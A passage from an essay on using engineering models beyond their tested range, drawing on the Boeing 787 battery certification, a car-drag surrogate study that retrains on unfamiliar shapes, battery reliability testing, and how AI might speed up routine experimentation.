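FAA engineers, and Boeing engineers authorized to act for the FAA, reviewed the safety assessment without noticing the gap. The NTSB says Boeing should have accounted for a failure that spreads, because the data were limited and the consequences of being wrong were severe.

This case supports premise 3, since the errors were large and made an unsafe design look safe. It also shows that a regulator can write the right specification and still approve a product based on a model that doesn't represent that product.

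### Adding data for a new family of cars

When designers know which variables matter, they can often extend a model just by adding data. In *Knowledge-Constrained Shape Optimization with a Mixture-of-Experts Neural Operator for High-Confidence Design*, Fan, Bin and colleagues (2026) built a surrogate model that predicts the air resistance of cars. They made 150 variants each of a people carrier, an SUV and a sedan, simulated the airflow around all 450, and trained the surrogate on 360 of them. Its average error on test cars from the same three families was 1.16%.

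They then tested the surrogate on a different sedan. The average error rose to 14.88%, and when the surrogate compared two variants of the new car, it picked the one with less drag only 60% of the time, against 50% for guessing. The new car was conventional, but every sedan in the training data was a variant of a single shape.

The surrogate turns each shape into a list of numbers, and the program measures how far a new car's list is from those of the training cars. The new sedan failed all three of these distance tests, so the program classed it as unfamiliar. The program then made 150 variants of the sedan and simulated them. After Fan and colleagues retrained the surrogate on 120 of these, its error on 15 other variants was 1.84%, and it ranked pairs correctly 92% of the time. An optimizer used the retrained surrogate to find a version with 7.4% less drag in the simulator.

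The 15 test cars were variants of the same sedan, so the result doesn't show that the surrogate is now accurate for sedans in general. Extending it to the next unfamiliar car might take another 150 simulations.

A search can also go outside the tested range even when the type of design is familiar. For the SUV, the surrogate underestimated the drag of the best design from the first search by 2.8%. The program flagged that design as uncertain and simulated more cars like it. A second search then found a better design, which increased the simulated drag reduction from 4.4% to 8.0%.

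All of this extends the surrogate only to new simulations. It reduces the surrogate's error relative to the simulator, as retesting did in the power-module study. Nobody tested these cars in a wind tunnel, so the simulator's error relative to a real car is unknown.

### When extension becomes research

Using a model outside its tested range does not always require open-ended research. The car study needed no new science and was done mostly by software. The 100-nanometre air gap needs only a little more. Kinetic theory describes how the gas behaves, and the main unknown is how closely the molecules match a wall's temperature after hitting it. A laboratory can measure that for the manufacturer's own surfaces.

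The 787 batteries are a harder case because the designers didn't know that a ground wire would matter. Physicists already understood heat, short circuits and electric arcs, so the spreading failure required no new law of nature. Once engineers have identified a variable, they can test it in few trials. Suppose they list ten details of how a battery is installed, each either present or absent. There are 1,024 combinations, but six well-chosen tests can cover every combination of settings for any two details, and the ground wire can be attached in three of the six. If nobody lists the ground wire, even testing all 512 combinations of the other nine details could miss its effect.

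Predicting creep in new steels is closer to open research, because specialists still disagree about which processes weaken the metal over decades. Nobody can yet fill in a table to determine whether a new alloy will last 60 years.

AI systems could make the routine part much faster when tests are quick, as with Thompson's circuits, or when laboratories can run many at once, as with OpenAI's proteins. An AI that ran the tests could choose the conditions where its model's predictions are most uncertain, measure the results and refit the model.

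Some tests can't go faster, no matter how skilled the experimenter is. To be 95% confident that a battery vents less than once in 10 million hours, engineers need 30 million battery-hours without venting. A thousand batteries running continuously would take 3.4 years to reach that total. An AI might find a valid way to speed up the ageing, but someone would have to check it against batteries that had aged normally.

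AI could also help people find variables they have forgotten. A system that draws on the literature about batteries, wiring and past accidents might have flagged the ground wire. There is still little evidence for this. The WingBench agent stopped relying on its own predictor, but that is easier than identifying a possible physical effect that appears in none of the data. When an AI tests its own design, a separate team or system should choose some of the tests so that they are independent of the model behind the design.

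Engineers can sometimes make a product safe without fully explaining why it failed. The Japan Transport Safety Board never established what caused the short circuit in the Boeing 787's battery. Boeing changed the battery to make a failure less likely to spread, and put it in a steel enclosure with a duct that carries smoke out of the aircraft. To design the enclosure, engineers had to know how much heat and gas a burning battery releases, which they can measure by burning one.
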